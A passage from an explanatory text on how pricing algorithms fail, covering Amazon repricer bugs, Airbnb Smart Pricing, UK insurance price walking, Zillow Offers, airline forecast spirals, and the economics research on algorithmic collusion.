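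Errors in Amazon's own data have also led repricing software to set wrong prices. Informed Repricer's *Incident involving incorrect shipping prices* (2017) reports that in September 2017 wrong values in Amazon's shipping reports led the software to miscalculate some prices, and that the company held back price changes for the affected items. Sellers on Amazon's European forum later described a similar problem in an undated thread, *Amazon price bug my fba items selling for 70% cheaper*. They said Amazon's data feed had begun to show a delivery charge of £4.49 or £2.99 on FBA goods that had free delivery, so their repricers subtracted the charge from the item's price. For example, a repricer aiming for a total of £10 would charge £5.51, which is all the buyer would pay.

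In a second thread, *Possible Pricing Error*, one seller reported more than 300 sales, with £6 items selling for 67p at a loss of £2 to £3 each. Another, who had no repricing software, said Amazon's button for matching the featured offer had cut a price from £9.99 to £1.26. Amazon had not confirmed these accounts in the early replies, but several people using different repricers described the same fault. If they were right, the cause was a data error.

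In the first thread, a seller responded by adding £4.49 to every minimum price, which suggests that the repricer compared the minimum with the total including delivery. If so, the minimum relied on the same wrong number as the rest of the calculation, and a £10 minimum allowed a price of £5.51 before delivery.

### Price bounds as a repair

Amazon UK had decided to tighten its rules before the penny prices appeared. EcommerceBytes reports that a repricing fault in 2012 had reportedly hit about 100 merchants, and that Amazon wrote to sellers the week before the RepricerExpress failure. From 14 January 2015, sellers could no longer opt out of all its checks for pricing errors. They would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product, or Amazon would apply default rules and deactivate any listing whose price looked like a mistake. After the failure, Doherty advised sellers to leave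 Amazon's price alerts switched on.

A repricer that computes £8 against its own floor of £10 normally charges £10 and carries on selling. If a price below the minimum reaches Amazon, however, the offer becomes inactive and the seller receives an email, according to *How to Avoid Repricing Errors*, a guest post on RepricerExpress's site. The seller loses sales but keeps the stock. Amazon's check is also separate from the repricer, so a bug in one need not disable the other. Repricer.com (formerly RepricerExpress) also requires a minimum and a maximum, and its help page *Potential pricing errors* warns that these are separate from Amazon's limits.

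It also matters where in the software prices are checked. Informed Repricer runs its checks last, just before it sends a price to Amazon. After the 2018 bug, it added a check that compares the marketplace's data on an offer with its own records, and it discards any price change that fails. Feedvisor also checks each price against the seller's range just before publication, and flags minimum and maximum prices that look illogical given the item's cost. In *Nightmare Amazon-Repricing-Glitch Before Christmas*, written for Feedvisor, Ben-David (2014) makes the sales claim that the company's customers are "100% protected".

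Bounds take work to set and can block prices that a seller wants. A reader of ChannelX (2014), a trade news site, complained that setting minimums for thousands of listings would take weeks, though bulk uploads might help. In a forum thread called *Fix Price Alerts*, a seller tried to raise one price from about 68 to 163 but could not get past Amazon's warning of a high pricing error. An alert strict enough to catch the fly book's price early would also stop some sellers from raising a price on purpose.

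A floor also limits what sellers can lose when rivals exploit their repricing rules, though it does not prevent the tactic. Another ChannelX reader described a radio caller who set his prices by hand and lowered them so that competitors' repricers would follow. Once the competitors had sold out at a thin margin, he raised his prices again.

Even a working bound does not ensure a good price. With a ceiling of $500, the loop would still have pushed profnath's new copy up to $500, while used ones sold from $35.54. A more thorough repair changes the pricing rule. Suppose profnath had decided that the book was worth about $100 and set its price halfway between $100 and bordeebook's price. The combined factor would have been about 0.64, and the two prices would have settled at roughly $137 and $174.

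## Proxy goals and wrong forecasts

A wrong objective and a wrong forecast can lead to the same bad price, as the coffee seller's price of 35 showed. The seller can often tell which one caused it by comparing what the software predicted with what happened.

### Revenue in place of profit

Suppose a seller with no rivals pays 30 for each unit and sells 100 − 2p units at a price of p. Revenue is p × (100 − 2p), which is highest at a price of 25. At that price, the seller takes in 1,250 from 50 units that cost 1,500, and loses 250. Profit is (p − 30) × (100 − 2p), which is highest at a price of 40. At that price, the seller sells 20 units and earns 200.

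When demand is linear, as it is here, the price that maximises revenue is lower than the price that maximises profit by half the unit cost, which is 15 here. Revenue is therefore a good proxy for profit when one more sale costs almost nothing, as with a software download, but a poor one when each sale is expensive to supply.

A wrong demand forecast could not have produced the price of 25, because software that maximises profit on a single sale, and knows the unit cost, never charges less than that cost. A price of 35 could come from either a proxy goal or a wrong forecast. The software will set that price if a manager tells it to sell 30 units a week, or if a manager asks for maximum profit and the software wrongly estimates demand at 80 − 2p. Either way, the manager sells 30 units and earns 150 instead of 200, but the software predicts 30 sales in the first case and 10 in the second.

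### Airbnb's Smart Pricing

Airbnb hosts set their own prices and the company takes a percentage of each booking (*Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing Two-sided Marketplaces*, 2026), so its income rises with booking revenue. Hosts also bear the cost of cleaning the property and dealing with guests. In *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies*, Huang (2021) estimates this cost at about $38 a night for the median listing in San Francisco, where the median price was $150.

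Airbnb launched Smart Pricing in November 2015. According to *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), when a host turns it on, the listing automatically takes Airbnb's recommended prices, within limits the host sets. Huang describes the algorithm as revenue-maximising. He simulated Airbnb using such an algorithm to set every price in San Francisco, and also simulated a compromise in which the host chooses a base price and the software decides how it varies from night to night.

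| Simulated outcome | Hosts set prices | Software maximises revenue | Host sets base price, software varies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median price in the last month before the stay | $133.66 | $99.27 | $118.49 |
| Median occupancy | 73% | 90% | 79% |
| Median host's quarterly profit | $2,350 | $2,160 | $2,420 |
| Airbnb's revenue | $2.36 million | $2.40 million | $2.42 million |

With the revenue-maximising software, 56% of hosts would lose profit and 8% would leave the market, though guests would gain from the lower prices. A compromise in which hosts and Airbnb share control over prices is better for the typical host, because hosts know what a night costs them and Airbnb knows how demand changes. It would also earn Airbnb slightly more than full control would.

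The real algorithm is less direct. Colyer's *Customized regression model for Airbnb dynamic pricing* summarises a 2018 paper in which Airbnb's engineers described it. They had first tried to maximise revenue using estimated demand curves, but tests on the live site showed that this often failed to maximise hosts' revenue. An accurate curve for each listing and night was too hard to estimate. They instead trained the software with two substitute measures in mind:

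- Price decrease recall is the share of unbooked nights for which the software suggests less than the host charged. If it suggests a lower price for three of five unbooked nights, the score is 60%. Used alone, this measure would favour giving rooms away.
- Booking regret measures how far the suggestions fall below the prices that guests paid. If the shortfalls on five booked nights are 14%, 6%, 5%, 0% and 0%, the score is the median, 5%.

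Both scores are proxies for revenue, which is a proxy for the host's profit, and neither includes the host's costs. If a night listed at $100 went unbooked and hosting a guest costs $60, a suggestion of $55 would improve the first score, but a booking at that price would lose the host $5. The host can prevent this by setting a minimum price. The software also starts from the host's price and adjusts it up or down, so the host's costs probably influence the suggestion indirectly.

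The best field evidence is more favourable to the tool than Huang's simulation. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, found that hosts who adopted Smart Pricing charged 5.7% less per night but took in 8.6% more revenue per day. The price cut in Huang's simulation was much larger, at 26%. Zhang and colleagues did not measure profit, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If revenue is the nightly rate times the number of nights booked, adopters hosted about 15% more nights. The cost of those extra nights would exceed the added revenue only for hosts whose cost per night was more than about 57% of their old rate. In Huang's estimates the median cost is about a quarter of the median price, so the typical adopter probably made more profit.

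Tech Brew (2021) reports that Airbnb also named reducing racial disparities as a goal of the tool. Before the launch, White hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with comparable properties. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap shrank by 71.3% among adopters, but that Black hosts were much less likely to adopt, so the gap across all hosts widened. They also argue that because the algorithm ignored race, its prices were further from the best price for Black hosts than for White hosts. That could happen if guests respond differently to price changes by Black and White hosts, since a single demand estimate would then be wrong for at least one group. This would be a forecasting error in a system whose objective is also questionable.

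Few hosts used the tool. *Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform* (Hanazawa, 2025) gives an adoption rate of 22% both in Zhang and colleagues' data and in the data from Foroughifar and Mehta's working paper, *The Challenges of Deploying an Algorithmic Pricing Tool*. Mehta also co-wrote Zhang and colleagues' paper, so the two figures may not be independent. Huang links hosts' resistance to the tool with their view that its prices were too low.

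Hanazawa found the opposite result when simulating Smart Pricing with the objective of maximising Airbnb's total commission in Tokyo instead of each host's revenue. Hosts using it would charge up to 1.5 times as much, and commission would rise by 37.73% on average. Prices would rise because the software would account for the bookings that one host's price cut takes from other hosts, which are left out when it maximises a single host's revenue. The coffee sellers in the earlier example charged 33.3 as rivals and 50 under one owner for the same reason.

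Hanazawa treats this as hypothetical, because Airbnb claims that the tool serves individual hosts. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* likewise describes the suggestions as aimed at each host's objectives. Hanazawa also had to guess which hosts used Smart Pricing by looking for low prices that changed daily. Still, the two simulations show that knowing Airbnb earns a percentage is not enough to predict whether its software would push prices up or down.

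If Smart Pricing failed anyone, it was hosts with high costs, for whom revenue was the wrong objective. Airbnb had little reason to reject the result. Its newer advice to hosts may be even less closely tied to their profit. RentalScaleUp's *Airbnb Is Building Its Own AI Pricing Model* points out that the company promotes changes by citing how often listings appear in searches, such as 22% more often for those that added a weekly discount. A host cannot tell from that figure whether the discount paid for itself.

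### Renewal prices for insurance

British home and motor insurers used software that aimed at profit itself, and its forecasts were good enough for them to charge their most loyal customers more. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the industry, described the method in its interim report *General insurance pricing practices* (2019). Most firms added together a customer's expected claims, the firm's expenses and a margin. They then adjusted the margin for each customer, using models of how likely that customer was to buy, renew or take extras at different prices. Some firms used more than 400 factors, which could include a customer's browser type and the time of day.

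In this example, two customers each cost £200 a year to insure. One shops around at renewal and the other rarely does. The insurer is choosing between two renewal prices. The probabilities are invented.

| Customer | Chance of renewing at £220 | Expected profit | Chance of renewing at £280 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops around | 80% | £16 | 15% | £12 |
| Rarely shops around | 95% | £19 | 90% | £72 |

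The software would charge the first customer £220 and the second £280, though both cost the same to insure. It might also charge new customers £180 and lose £20 on each in the first year, because it predicts that the insurer will recover the money later. The FCA found that prices for new customers were sometimes below cost, and that many firms kept raising the margin at each renewal after they had made back the discount, which the industry calls price walking.

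The FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018, and would have saved £1.2 billion, or £200 each, if they had paid the average for their risk. About one in three customers in its research who paid high prices showed at least one sign of vulnerability, such as low financial resilience. The FCA confirmed its main findings in September 2020 in its *General insurance pricing practices market study*.

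Most insurers' models did what the firms wanted, at customers' expense, so their objectives were not misspecified. A few firms found that some pricing factors were unintentionally correlated with vulnerability, and changed or dropped them. Their original objective had left out something they cared about. Most also capped the margin on each customer, though they often reduced existing high margins over several renewals.

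From 1 January 2022, the FCA banned insurers from charging a renewing customer more than an equivalent new customer. Insurers can still maximise profit, but the rule removes the option that did the most harm. For example, a firm that charged new customers £180 could no longer charge £280 at renewal, so it would have to raise its price for new customers.

The change in home insurance followed that pattern. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), the FCA's own evaluation, found that existing customers paid an average of £95.38 more than new ones before the ban and £49.17 more after it. The average price for existing customers hardly changed, from £272.02 to £271.53, while the average for new customers rose from £176.64 to £222.36. Inflation was high in those years, so the flat price saved existing customers money in real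 terms, but the averages do not show how much of that saving came from the ban.

Chan and colleagues estimated the effect of the ban by comparing groups of policies that had been price-walked with groups that had not. In motor insurance, prices fell by £6.63 per policy, worth about £1.6 billion over ten years, with a plausible range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had originally predicted £2.5 billion. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices.

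The evaluation also found mixed evidence on whether insurers had responded by selling worse policies. Average claims payouts were stable, but motor customers had to pay more of each claim themselves. Fairer Finance, a consumer group, criticised the FCA for distancing itself from the idea that the ban had sped up the "hollowing out" of cover. The group pointed to research cited by the FCA, which found that the number of basic "essentials" policies had tripled. A limit on price could encourage insurers to save money on quality, which is harder for customers to compare than price.

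Most of the breaches the FCA found after the ban were technical errors. For example, a system might calculate a renewal price without using the customer's updated details. Under the three-question test, these count as bugs and data errors, whereas the price walking before the ban was intentional.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, launched Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy homes, repair them and resell them. When an owner asked for an offer online, Zillow estimated what the home would sell for some months later, then subtracted its expected costs and a fee. In early 2021 it began using the Zestimate, its published estimate of a home's value, as an initial cash offer for some homes.

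Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021, up from 3,805 the quarter before, and sold 3,032, according to its shareholder letter. It wrote down its inventory by $304 million because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down was about $31,000 for each of the 9,790 homes it held at the end of September. The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it was still due to buy.

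On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

### The winner's curse

A company that buys homes can lose money even if its estimates of their value are right on average, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. The petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell described it in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971). The company that most overestimated an oil field tended to win the right to drill there.

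Suppose the company could resell each of 30 homes for $300,000 after all costs. Its software values ten of them at $280,000, ten at $300,000 and ten at $320,000, so the average estimate is right. The company offers $10,000 less than each estimate and plans to earn $10,000 per home. Owners know what their homes are worth, but will accept as little as $285,000 for a quick sale.

The owners who are offered $270,000 refuse. Those offered $290,000 or $310,000 accept, so the company buys 20 homes at an average of $300,000 and earns nothing. The next table compares this result with a case where the software's errors are twice as large and another where managers raise every offer by $15,000 to buy more homes.

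| Situation | Offers | Homes bought | Average price paid | Profit per home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | $270,000, $290,000, $310,000 | 20 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Errors twice as large | $250,000, $290,000, $330,000 | 20 | $310,000 | −$10,000 |
| Managers add $15,000 | $285,000, $305,000, $325,000 | 30 | $305,000 | −$5,000 |

The winner's curse is a model error, since the software estimates a home's value when it should estimate that value *given that the owner accepts the offer*. A company can correct for this by offering less when it is less certain of the value, though it will then buy fewer homes.

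The managers' increase is a different problem. Every owner accepts the higher offers, so the homes the company buys are no longer a biased selection, and the software's average estimate for them, $300,000, is correct. The company loses money because it chose to pay more than its software's estimates.

### Explanations for Zillow's losses

Zillow blamed forecast error, and some evidence supports this explanation. The company had to predict prices months ahead during the pandemic, when price growth was unusually fast and then slowed. Its errors went both ways, as it had earned more than it planned on homes sold earlier in 2021. After the closure, it reported selling its remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had projected, so even the write-down may have been based on a forecast that was too pessimistic.

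Opendoor, Zillow's larger rival, was buying homes in the same market but did not take a comparable write-down in the third quarter of 2021. It lost $928 million in the same quarter of 2022, after mortgage rates had risen sharply. Forecasting house prices was a risk for the whole industry, but that does not explain why Zillow's large losses came first.

Purchase targets may explain part of Zillow's loss. Parker and Putzier (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* that the company had fallen behind on purchases and raised its offers above the values its own system produced. The company called this effort Project Ketchup internally. Purchases more than doubled from one quarter to the next, which fits this account. If the report is right, Zillow used the number of homes bought as a proxy for building a profitable business, and pursuing that proxy caused part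 of the loss.

Zillow's first explanation was a shortage of renovation capacity. On 18 October 2021, two weeks before the closure, it said it would sign no new contracts to buy homes that year because of a backlog of repairs. Delays raise costs and force a company to predict prices further ahead, so they probably made the losses worse, but they do not explain why Zillow paid too much for the homes.

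Zillow most likely overpaid for homes because of both bad forecasts and pressure to buy. How much each contributed is unknown, because Zillow has not published its estimates, offers and resale prices for individual homes. The forecasts were at fault if the estimates for the homes it bought were too high, and the purchase targets were at fault if the estimates were accurate but Zillow offered more. Zillow had a reason to blame the forecasts, since it is less embarrassing to have misjudged an unpredictable market than to have decided to overpay.

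Shareholders sued Zillow in Seattle in November 2021, alleging that the company had credited its growth to better pricing and operations while it was raising its offers in order to buy more homes. In December 2022 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. In August 2024 he certified the case as a class action, which allowed shareholders to pursue the remaining claims together. Neither ruling decided whether Zillow had misled them.

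### Forecasts that learn from their own limits

Zillow could at least see its errors when it resold the homes, but an airline's software can make a forecast that appears accurate only because the software's own decisions made it come true. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analysed this problem in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*.

Airlines often sell identical seats at two fares and hold some back for travellers who will pay the higher one. Their pricing software decides how many to hold back by forecasting demand at the high fare from past sales. But some people who would have paid the high fare buy a cheap ticket if one is available. The software then records too little high-fare demand and holds back fewer seats on the next flight. More cheap tickets go on sale, more people who would have paid the high fare buy them, and the forecast falls again.

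Suppose a plane has 100 seats, with fares of $100 and $300. For each flight, 120 people try to book, in random order. All of them would pay $100, and half would pay $300 if there were no cheap seats left. The software holds back as many seats as it expects to sell at $300, and starts with a correct forecast of 60.

The first 40 people therefore buy cheap tickets, including about 20 who would have paid $300. Of the 80 people left, 40 will pay the high fare, so the airline sells 40 seats at $300 and 20 stay empty. The software then estimates high-fare demand at 40 and holds back only 40 seats on the next flight.

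| Flight | Seats held back | Sold at $100 | Sold at $300 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 40 | 40 | $16,000 |
| Second | 40 | 60 | 30 | $15,000 |
| Third | 30 | 70 | 25 | $14,500 |
| After many flights | 20 | 80 | 20 | $14,000 |

The process settles when the software forecasts 20 high-fare sales and the airline makes 20. Every seat is full and the forecast is correct, so a manager would see no problem in either figure. The first flight earned $2,000 more, but its 20 empty seats would have looked more like a mistake.

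Revenue is a sound objective in this example if an extra passenger costs almost nothing. The fault is in the model, which treats the number of high-fare tickets sold as the number of people willing to buy one. More data from the same system would not help, because the model makes the same mistake on every flight. Cooper and colleagues proved mathematically that the spiral occurs under certain conditions, but they did not measure how much revenue airlines have lost this way.

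The airline could discover the error by selling no cheap tickets on one flight. It would sell 60 seats at $300 and earn $18,000, even with 40 seats empty. It could also use a forecasting model that accounts for people choosing between fares. A model that leaves out rivals' prices has a similar weakness, because it attributes some changes in sales to customers when rivals caused them.

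## How pricing algorithms can raise prices without an agreement

The two coffee sellers in the earlier example would each earn 2,500 a week at a price of 50 and 2,222 at the Nash price of 33.3, but either could earn 2,812.5 by undercutting a rival that stayed at 50. Human sellers sometimes avoid undercutting each other by agreeing on a price, which competition law forbids. Pricing software can keep prices above 33.3 without an agreement. It may learn to respond to a price cut with cuts of its own. It may underestimate the gain from a cut because its demand model leaves out the rival. Or it may follow a rule that reacts to the rival's cuts so quickly that they are unprofitable.

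### Rewards and punishments

Suppose seller A cuts its price to 37.5 for a week, and both sellers then charge 33.3 for some weeks before returning to 50. A gains 312.5 in the first week and loses 278 in each week at 33.3. The cut is still profitable after one week of punishment, but not after two if A cares about the coming weeks nearly as much as about this one. Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by the threat of such punishment.

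Q-learning is a method that could discover this by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face, such as "both sellers charged 50 last week", and a column for each price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of all future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates one cell:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (this period's profit + δ × best value in the next row).

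The learning rate α is the weight on the newest result. The discount factor δ is the value of profit one period later relative to profit now.

Let the learning rate α be 0.15 and the discount factor δ be 0.95. Charging 50 forever is then worth 2,500 / (1 − 0.95), or 50,000. Suppose the program's table has this value right but values a cut to 37.5 at 50,100. If two weeks at 33.3 follow every cut, the cut is actually worth about 49,800. One trial lowers the estimate only to about 50,055, so the program would still choose to cut. After three trials the estimate is about 49,983, which is below 50,000, so the program stays at 50.

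A learning program must try each price many times in each situation, including prices that look bad. This is slow because each trial corrects only one cell in the program's table of estimates. When two learning programs compete, each one's behaviour also changes while the other is estimating the effect of its own prices. There is no proof that either table will become accurate.

### The 2020 simulations

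In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two such programs compete in a simulated market. Each could charge one of 15 prices, from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price, and stored only the last price of each seller. Each program's table therefore had 3,375 cells, one for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 situations. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. They chose prices at random at first, then less and less often. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and ended a session once neither program's highest-rated price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods.

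They measured the result by the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

The profit gain is 0% at the Nash price and 100% at the monopoly price. Across the settings tested, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. Coffee sellers with a profit gain of 80% would earn 2,444 each, which they could do by charging about 42.5. That price is only 55% of the way from the Nash price of 33.3 to the monopoly price of 50, because profit changes little near its peak. The profit gain therefore overstates how close prices are to the monopoly level.

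To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival for one period and then let it choose freely again. The rival cut its own price in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival lowered its price to about 1.54, or 13% less. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods, and in more than 95% of cases the forced cut lost money overall.

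Two further tests support the idea that the programs had learned to punish. Punishment cannot deter a seller that cares little about the future, and when the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. The gain was also small when the programs had no memory of past prices. Adding competitors reduced it to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that the programs learn slowly. At mid-range settings they needed 850,000 periods on average, which is 97 years if a period lasts an hour. A company could train its software in a simulation first, but the real rival would differ from the simulated one. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. With further training, the gain recovered much of its loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, but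 that would still take years with hourly pricing.

Better algorithms learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a method called soft actor-critic, which replaces the table of estimates with a smooth function, so that one observation also informs the estimates for nearby prices. His programs could reach high prices supported by punishment in about 50,000 periods, or six years of hourly prices, but did so less reliably than table-based programs. Their average profit gain was about 30%, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in only 36% of tests. Another method passed a profit gain of 80% in about 5,000 periods, but its programs charged high prices whatever the rival did, so they did not punish price cuts.

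The results also depend on the choice of algorithm. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, most bandit algorithms ended at or near the Nash price, as did markets in which sellers used different algorithms. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that high prices disappeared when short-sighted programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, based on what those prices would have earned. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the programs in that study explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random do learn real collusion.

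Other critics think the high prices arise because pricing programs stop exploring before they learn that undercutting is profitable. Bichler and colleagues cite work by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the most direct test of whether pricing programs deter undercutting. Den Boer and colleagues had pointed out that prices can fall and recover after a forced cut even when the programs' strategies contain no real punishment scheme, so a proper test has to check every way of undercutting, including long sequences of cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs and reproduced the original pattern, in which a single forced cut was unprofitable for 92% of pairs. They then froze each program and calculated the best possible plan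 against it, which raised the other seller's profit by 17.5% on average.

Three of their other results also count against a learned threat:

- When they forced a program to *raise* its price, the rival still cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- They matched the programs with an opponent that would charge a high price until someone undercut it, and the Nash price for ever afterwards. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it.
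- In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same long-run pattern from every possible starting point, so the recovery after a cut need not have anything to do with the cut.

Calvano and colleagues had found the last feature in 92% of their own sessions and interpreted it as a sign that the programs restart cooperation after any disturbance. They also pointed out that after a small forced cut, both prices fall further before they recover, which is hard to explain as a mechanical return. The 17.5% gain is stronger evidence than either interpretation of the recovery, because a threat that leaves such a large gain available is a weak deterrent. That figure may overstate the problem, though, because most of the pairs trained for a fixed time. For five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study, it was 10.4%.

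The high prices in these simulations are well established, but their cause is disputed. If the programs sustain them by punishing price cuts, then they achieved the objective the sellers gave them, long-run profit, at the buyers' expense. If the critics are right, the cause is a model error, since a program with an accurate model of its rival would have undercut it. This error is unusual because it raises both sellers' profits. Each seller might want to correct its own software but would not want its rival to do the same.

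### Demand models that leave out the rival

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies a method that is much simpler than Q-learning and probably closer to what many firms do. The software fits a line to the seller's past prices and sales, charges the price that maximises estimated profit, adds the result to its data, and repeats. The line estimates sales from the seller's own price alone, without any information about rivals.

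In the coffee market, each seller's true sales are 100 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price). If both sellers charge 30 one week, 40 the next and 45 the week after, each sells 70, 60 and then 55 units. The line q = 100 − p, where q is a seller's sales and p is its own price, fits all three weeks perfectly. The price that maximises p × (100 − p) is 50, so each seller arrives at the monopoly price without knowing that a rival exists. When both charge 50 the next week, each sells 50 units, as the software predicted.

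The mistake would show only if one seller changed its price alone. At a price of 37.5, the line predicts 62.5 sales and a profit of 2,344, less than 2,500, but the seller would actually sell 75 units and earn 2,812.5.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, which occurs when an estimate attributes to one variable the effect of another that moves with it. Suppose the rival's price in the data tends to be higher by k when the seller's own price is higher by 1. The fitted line then has a slope of −2 + k instead of −2, so customers appear less sensitive to price than they are. If both sellers make the same error and their prices settle, each charges 100 / (3 − k).

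| Rise in the rival's price for each rise of 1 (k) | Fitted demand | Price | Sales, predicted and actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133.3 − 2p | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 0.5 | 120 − 1.5p | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 − p | 50 | 50 |

When sellers experiment separately, k starts at about zero, but Baek and colleagues show why it can rise. Suppose both coffee sellers try random prices around 20. Their first estimates are sound, and each moves to its best reply, which is 30. Each seller's data now contain a period when both prices were low, followed by one when both were higher, so k rises above zero and the line becomes flatter. Both sellers then raise their prices again, which strengthens the pattern.

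Baek and colleagues prove that prices end above the Nash price if both sellers' average trial prices are below their best replies to each other's average, or if both are above. Averages of 20 and 25 meet this condition because both are below the best replies, 31.3 and 30, so both sellers will raise their prices. Averages of 25 and 45 do not, because one seller will raise its price and the other will lower it. With two sellers, the condition covers at least a quarter of all possible combinations. In their calculations, high prices also occurred when the condition was not met.

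When both sellers start from the same average price and vary their prices very little, that average exactly determines the long-run price. If it is between the Nash price and the monopoly price, prices stay there, but if it is below the Nash price, they rise to the monopoly price. Low introductory prices can therefore be worse for buyers in the long run than high ones. For example, coffee sellers who try prices around 20 end up at 50, while those who try prices around 40 remain near 40.

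The researchers' numerical example is equivalent to the coffee market, but in different units. In one test, both sellers tried 100 prices around 33, just below the Nash price, and then set prices using their estimates for 9,900 periods. About a quarter of the 2,500 simulated runs stayed near 33.3, and the rest ended close to 50. Varying the trial prices more brought the results closer to the Nash price, because it gave each seller more data in which its own price moved independently of the other's.

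### A simulated rental market

Baek and colleagues also simulated the market for flats in Boston, using 801 representative rentals and 920 representative households drawn from survey data. They took estimates of how renters respond to price from earlier research, and treated each rental as a separate firm whose software ignored the others. After 50 periods of trial rents and 450 of estimated ones, rents were above the Nash level across most of the starting points they tried. Rents stayed closest to that level when the trial rents had been near it. Most of the increase came within 50 periods, and some of it within five, so this mechanism raises rents much faster than Q-learning.

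The simulation shows that the effect persists in a market with many different products. It cannot show whether Boston rents are too high, because the researchers assumed that the observed rents were the Nash rents. Under that assumption, rents about 25% above the observed ones would maximize joint profit. The simulated software used only its own flat's history, unlike the RealPage software at issue in the American rent cases.

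### When independent experiments bring prices down

Other studies of the same kind of misspecified demand model report less worrying results. Baek and colleagues describe two 2026 papers, by Light and Wang and by Yang and colleagues, in which sellers keep making small random changes to their prices. Prices converge to the Nash price if these changes are independent, and rise above it only if the changes are correlated or the sellers imitate each other's prices. Lin and Sarıtaç also found conditions under which prices settle at the competitive level. An earlier paper by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, who also analysed the spiral in airline forecasts, showed that prices can settle below, at or above the Nash price, depending on the first few observations.

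These findings are compatible. In the model of Baek and colleagues, sellers experiment once and then stop, so most later price changes are shared reactions to similar data. A seller that keeps experimenting also keeps collecting evidence on what happens when only its own price changes, which moves k back towards zero. Whether this mechanism raises real prices therefore depends on how often firms vary their prices at random, which nobody seems to have measured.

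Two sellers can also end up testing the same prices at the same time if they use the same software. A bandit algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) favours prices that it has rarely tried, and makes no random choices. Baek and colleagues cite a result by Hansen and colleagues that, when sales don't vary randomly, two copies of UCB charge identical prices from the third round onwards. Each copy then earns 2,500 when both charge 50 and 2,222 when both charge 33.3, so it settles on 50. Bichler and colleagues found that the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers.

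Under the three-question test, leaving out the rival is a model error. The objective is profit, and a model that included the rival's price would have led both sellers to 33.3. The airline software in the earlier example also made forecasts that came true because of its own decisions, but the airline lost money, so an audit of its revenue might eventually have found the fault. The coffee sellers have less reason to look for a fault, because their forecasts are accurate, their profits are higher than under competition, and only the buyers are worse off.

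### Rules that react quickly

The third mechanism raises prices without sellers punishing each other or misestimating demand. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) examine what happens when some sellers can change prices more often than others, or can commit to a rule that depends on rivals' prices.

Suppose seller B sets its price once a week, while seller A's software updates every hour and always charges the best reply, 25 + r/4, where r is B's price. B knows that if it raises its price by 4, A will raise its own by 1, so B will lose fewer customers than if A's price stayed the same. B's best price is then 35.7 instead of the Nash price of 33.3, and A responds with 33.9. B earns 2,232 and A earns 2,302, both more than the Nash profit of 2,222. The faster seller has the lower price and the higher profit. Brown and MacKay found the same pattern in prices for allergy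 medicines at five online retailers, where the two that could change prices within an hour were the cheapest.

If both sellers use fast rules, prices can go higher. In a letter to the CMA, MacKay and Brown give the example of a rule that cuts the seller's price by $0.01 for every $0.03 that a rival cuts, and say that many current algorithms have this simple form. In the coffee market, such a rule could be

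p = 25 + r/3.

If both sellers use this rule, each charges 37.5 and earns 2,344. Suppose B cuts its price by 3, to 34.5. If A kept its price at 37.5, B would earn 2,363, more than before. But A's rule lowers A's price to 36.5, and B earns only 2,329. A's response is small and proportionate, and it also applies to price increases, but it is enough to remove B's incentive to undercut.

Sellers can sustain higher prices when their pricing rules respond more strongly to each other's prices. If each rule changes the seller's price by s for every change of 1 in the rival's, neither seller wants to change its price when both charge 100 / (3 − s). At s = 1, when each seller matches the other's price changes exactly, this gives the monopoly price of 50. The formula is the same as for the faulty demand estimates, with s in place of k, so a seller whose data make it seem that the rival's price always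 moves with its own will choose the same price as a seller whose rival actually responds that way.

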